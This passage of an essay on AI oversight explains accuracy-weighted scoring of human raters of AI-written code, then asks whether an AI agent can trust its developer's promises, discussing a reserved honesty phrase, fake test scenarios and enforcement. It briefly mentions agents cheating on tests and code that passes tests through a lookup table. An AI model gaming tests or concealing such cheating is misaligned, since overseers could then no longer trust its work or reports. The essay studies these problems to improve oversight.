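The scoring rule has to make honesty the best way to keep influence. A simple rule of this kind works as follows. A rater reports a probability $r$ that a piece of code is sound, and the developer later learns the truth $y$, which is 1 if the code is sound and 0 if not. The developer then multiplies the rater's weight by

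$$1 - \tfrac12 (r-y)^2$$

Suppose the rater thinks there is a 70% chance that the code is sound. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and she expects to keep 89.5% of her weight. If she reports 1 to push the agent harder, her expected error is 0.3 and she expects to keep 85%. After 20 such rounds, an honest rater's expected weight is about 2.8 times that of a rater who always exaggerates. A false report therefore reduces the rater's expected influence, much as false praise costs a manager money when praise comes with a bonus.

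Hao and Duan measure the result by regret, meaning how much worse the combined feedback does over time than the most accurate rater would have done alone. With ordinary averaging, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, because averaging doesn't identify the most accurate rater. Their scheme keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ and is a tenth as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100.

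This protection depends on the rater caring about her future influence. In her last round she has no future influence to lose by exaggerating, and a contractor who expects to leave next week has almost none. The scheme also requires that reports can later be checked against something independent of the raters. No later event shows whether 0.4 or 0.8 was the right amount of commenting, so weighting raters by accuracy cannot resolve disagreements about taste.

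Weighting raters by their accuracy does harm if the developer measures accuracy against a poor standard. Suppose the developer checks their reports against the six tests that the lookup table passes. The reviewer who reads the code and reports the fault then looks inaccurate each time and loses influence to colleagues who only glance at the test results. To avoid this, a developer could check a random sample of reports thoroughly, for example with new tests, and base the weights on that sample alone.

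### Whether an agent can believe its developer

All these methods try to get truthful reports from people. A developer may also need an AI agent to believe what it reads. For instance, a developer might promise an agent that it will not be punished for admitting that it cheated on a test. Unlike a reward, a promise works only if the agent believes it.

Agents have good reason to doubt such statements. Developers test agents with invented emails, companies and offers, because the real situations would be dangerous or rare. Researchers also train models on false documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with their opposite accounts of a grader.

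Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AI systems whose goals differ from their developers', proposes that a developer reserve a phrase for honest statements and make sure its models know the rule. The developer could still use invented scenarios as long as it left the phrase out. Forethought, a research organisation, has drafted an honesty policy towards AI systems for developers to consider.

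Other people can copy the phrase, which makes it weaker evidence that an offer is real. Suppose one in a thousand offers that an agent reads is a real offer from its developer, and the rest are tests or inventions by users. Before checking for the phrase, an agent that went by these proportions would give each offer a 0.1% chance of being real. If every real offer carries the phrase and only one false offer in 10,000 does, the phrase raises that chance to 91%. If 1% of false offers carry it, the chance is only 9%. The phrase is useful only if copies are extremely rare. A developer can delete the phrase from users' messages and web pages before the agent reads them, but it cannot do this when someone else runs the model from stolen or published parameters.

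The phrase could also make statements without it less believable. An agent might apply the argument that silence means the worst news, and take a missing phrase as a sign that the statement is false. The developer can keep this effect small by using the phrase rarely. If half of the developer's statements are true and one in a hundred of the true ones carries the phrase, a missing phrase lowers the chance that a statement is true from 50% to 49.7%.

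Such a policy also limits testing, because a developer that never attaches the phrase to a false offer cannot use false offers to find out how an agent responds to offers it believes. The developer can still test with real offers that it keeps. If keeping every offer would cost too much, it can say truthfully that it will honour one in a hundred, chosen at random. Treiman and colleagues paid their participants for one round in 24, and the participants still had a reason to take every round seriously. Some offers, such as access to a weapons laboratory, would be too dangerous to honour even once, and developers would have to keep testing those with false offers that don't carry the phrase.

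Enforcement is the hardest problem. An agent cannot take its developer to court, and the developer could change the policy or train the agent on a false account of how well the policy has been kept. Lin and Chen's learning agent could rely on an overseer's record because it saw how its own choices turned out. Many AI agents don't remember past conversations, and the developer decides what they learn about the past. Outside auditors could examine every use of the phrase and publish what they find. A lie that became public would damage the developer's credibility with customers, employees and any later model that learned about it. These measures would discourage the developer from lying, but they wouldn't give the agent proof that the developer is truthful, because the agent would still have to believe that the audit was real.

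Developers have so far promised little of this kind. Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that it cares about being honest with Claude, but has to balance this against other needs, including tests in artificial scenarios. The company hopes to find ways for Claude to trust it when trust matters. This is a statement of intent, with no reserved phrase and no penalty for a breach. Anthropic made a more specific promise in November 2025, to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An auditor could check whether Anthropic has kept the files much more easily than whether it has been honest in millions of prompts.
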